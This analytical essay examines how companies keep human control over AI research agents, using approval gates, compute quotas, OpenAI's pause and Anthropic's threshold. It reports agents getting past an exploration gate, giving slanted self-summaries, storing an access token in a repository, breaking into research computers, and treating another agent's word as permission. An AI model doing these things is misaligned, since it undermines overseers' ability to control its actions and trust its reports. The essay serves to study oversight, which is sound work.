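Usage records support part of this, since high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. But an agent can shape a decision without writing a plan. If it tests eight designs overnight and presents the best two, the researcher chooses between those two after the agent has already rejected six. According to Anthropic's figures, AI led about a quarter of the company's research and development by August, with people supervising, but the figures don't show how often a supervisor changed anything.

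### Six decisions in one project

A company can control a research project without approving every step if people keep the decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences. The chatbot project, which tests whether examples that admit ignorance reduce confident wrong answers, has about six such decisions. The table shows one workable arrangement, with illustrative delays, for a version of the project that takes ten working days and 500 GPU-hours.

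| Decision | Who decides | Evidence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The team leader | Rival questions, and what the company would do differently after each answer | Half a day |
| Approving the test | A researcher from another team | A one-page plan, filed before any run | Half a day |
| Releasing compute | A program for the first 20 GPU-hours, the team leader for the other 480 | The result of a small trial | None at first, then half a day |
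| Accepting the result | The researcher who approved the test | A clean rerun, held-back questions and 50 answers read in full | One day |
| Scaling up | The head of the product and a safety reviewer, who must both agree | The accepted result and a trial with a few customers | One week |
| Ending the project | The team leader, on dates fixed in advance | Approaches not yet tried, and the budget left | None |

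An agent can draft the list of questions, and the draft would probably be useful, since the experts in the shadow evaluations found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable. But the team leader may know things the agent doesn't, such as that another team is about to replace the chatbot. Even a well-designed project isn't worth ten days if no answer would change what the company does.

The hedging problem takes the least compute to fix if the reviewer catches it when approving the test. The reviewer should ask how a useless chatbot could pass. One way is to hedge every answer. The team could fix this before training by also penalizing hedges on answers the chatbot gets right. If they find the problem after training, they may need another 500 GPU-hours.

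The computers should enforce any limit on computing power as a quota, because agents can lose track of written limits during a long project, as both agents did with the page limit in the shadow evaluations. Limits on access should be enforced too. In one run, Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent had saved an access token in the project's code repository, where anyone who could read the code could have copied it. A mistake like this can do less damage if the agent holds keys only for its current stage.

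Before accepting the result, the reviewer reads answers that a program picked at random. The agent's own summary is a poor substitute, since both agents in the shadow evaluations gave too much weight to their one favorable reviewer. The decision to scale up has the longest delay because a mistake would hurt customers and because a team that has spent two weeks on a method will want to see it used.

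Agents can stop a crashed run by themselves, but they shouldn't decide when to end the project. In the shadow evaluations they stopped too early, and they had to hand in a paper even if they had no answer. A team leader should accept a report that there is no answer yet, and then decide whether to spend the remaining budget on an untried approach.

#### What the approvals cost

Approval delays before scaling up add two and a half days to a ten-day project, making it a quarter longer. If better agents cut the ten days to two, the same approvals would more than double the project's length, from 2 days to 4.5. Faster agents therefore increase the pressure to drop approvals, even if each approval takes no longer.

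A laboratory can reduce the loss by having agents work on one project while another waits for approval. The reviewers' time then limits how many projects it can run. If the approvals for one project take eight hours, ten projects every two weeks need one full-time reviewer, and thirty need three.

An approval is worth its delay when

chance of catching a serious mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the delay.

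Spending half a day checking the plan for a ten-day project saves time on average if the reviewer catches a project-ruining flaw in more than 5% of plans. By the same rule, an agent shouldn't wait half a day for permission to make a choice it can undo in ten minutes. An agent can undo most of its choices this quickly, provided that someone would notice the bad ones.

### A gate the agent could open

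Kirgis and colleagues tried to enforce one of these decisions in the shadow evaluations. In the pilot runs, agents had committed to an approach too early, so the researchers added a gate that kept an agent from writing its paper until it had explored for 48 hours or a subagent had rated its exploration as sufficient.

The agents still committed too early. The Personas agent did so after only five hours. The TabPFN agent explored into the second day but settled on its main finding 40 hours ahead of its own schedule.

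A subagent is a poor gatekeeper because it is another copy of the same model and probably has the same low standard for how much exploration is enough. The subagent that reviewed the finished papers was too lenient. Letting the agent ask repeatedly would make the problem worse. If a subagent wrongly approves 30% of the time, and the agent can ask five new subagents whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly approves is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Agents may also treat another agent's word as permission, as one did during the attack on Hugging Face.

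A fixed 48-hour wait would have been harder to evade, but an agent could still explore for only five hours and spend the other 43 polishing the method it had already chosen. A better condition for the Personas project would have been results from all three planned methods, on data the agent hadn't picked by hand. A program could check that the three results existed, and a person could judge whether each method had been tested fairly.

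When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they put a different gate outside the agent's control. If the agent stopped with time and money left, another copy of the model reviewed the draft, and the scaffold sent the agent back to work. This kept the agent from quitting early, but not from spending its money too fast. A separate quota for each stage would have reserved some money for later stages.

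### OpenAI's pause and restrictions

In July and August 2026, people at OpenAI made similar decisions about the whole company's research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had broken into its research computers, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it uses for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Other research continued, including experiments on Astra-class models, the most advanced group. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for those experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures.

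On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI required the model to run on more secure systems. On September 1, the company announced a firmer conclusion in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Preliminary evidence was enough to justify the restriction because the company could lift it later, whereas lifting it wrongly could have done lasting harm.

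The restriction moved computing power more than it reduced it. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class work had been using *A* GPUs and other models *B*, then

0.172*B* = 0.85 × 0.592*A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9*A*.

Of every 100 GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, the number used for Astra-class work fell from about 25 to 10, while the number used for other models rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%. Some of this shift might have happened anyway, but OpenAI's researchers also said they had found other uses for the computing power. This kind of restriction can keep a dangerous model away from insecure computers, but it is a weak way to slow research as a whole.

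OpenAI had promised to slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk, which leaves the company to decide what is unacceptable. Its later proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before the company continued any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Currently, training continues until someone makes the case for stopping. OpenAI was still writing the framework in late September, and treats a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as a distant goal.

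Pauses may reduce research output less than routine monitoring does. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that safety monitoring at OpenAI has a 20% compute overhead. If every 100 GPU-hours of research need another 20 for monitoring, a fixed supply of GPUs supports about 83% (1/1.2) as much research as it would without monitoring. The two-week pause in July took up less than 4% of the year and affected only some of the company's work.

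### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic first wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. It declared that it had met the threshold in an amendment on November 10, 2026, five days after METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

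The declaration is based on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, concludes with some uncertainty that this model does not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because one judgment is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

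A company has good reason to act on expectations, because if the pace of progress has doubled and it takes six months to confirm this, it will by then have made a year's progress at the old pace. But relying on expectations also gives the company a lot of freedom over when to declare. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, almost four months before the declaration. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Outside reviewers can dispute Anthropic's judgment, but the company makes the decision.

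OpenAI says that whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, must depend on informed democratic choices as well as on the company's ability to preserve human control. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist wants regulators to make laboratories publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could then see when laboratories were getting close, but this wouldn't give them the power to stop a laboratory.

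A limit on the pace of research is also harder to act on than a limit on one model. When Astra looked dangerous, OpenAI could move it to more secure computers. But no single model or experiment makes a whole company's research twice as fast, and the GPU figures from August suggest that restricting one model would mostly shift work to other models. After declaring that it has met the threshold, Anthropic still has to decide which work, if any, to slow down.

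### Does approval become a formality?

As agents produce more, people may start approving work they haven't examined. The best evidence comes from the software company that doubled its developers' output, where the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment. Lighter review may have been adequate for code there, but it would be riskier for research conclusions.

The review load is also uneven. In August the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers used more than $7,000 of agent time a day, over ten times as much as the typical researcher. Fortune (2026) also highlights this gap. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000, according to Udinmwen. Spending only roughly indicates how much work there is to review, but a researcher with ten times as much agent work has no more hours to check it. A company-wide average could therefore look reassuring even if the heaviest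 users approved almost everything without reading it.

The opposing view is that people can leave most of the work to agents if they control a few high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's list of what people decide is close to this view, and its actions in July and August are evidence for it, because a handful of decisions changed what agents across the company could do. The shadow evaluations also give it some support, because people left nearly every choice between the question and the final grade to the agent and still rejected both bad papers. But people reviewed each paper only after the agent had finished, and a persuasive bad paper might have passed.

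Leaving people only a few decisions is risky if they don't recognize which decisions have high stakes. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation of models' hacking ability. A company whose senior staff decided only whether to scale up, pause or deploy models could have treated that evaluation as routine. People who make only a few decisions also need a way to hear about small warnings, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the attack.

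A high-level decision also can't be better than the evidence behind it. In the chatbot project, the head of the product decides whether to scale up, but probably won't read the chatbot's answers. If nobody else has read them either, the approval is a formality too. Reserving a short list of decisions for people therefore works only if someone has time to examine the evidence for each one, and if the agent doesn't control which evidence they see.

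A company could check whether its approvals are more than a formality by planting flawed plans among the real ones, much as Kanke planted errors to test AI auditors. If reviewers caught 5 of 20 planted flaws, the estimated catch rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 49%. Even at the top of that range, reviewers would be missing most such flaws. The company could then ask for fewer approvals, give reviewers more time for each, and see whether the catch rate rose.
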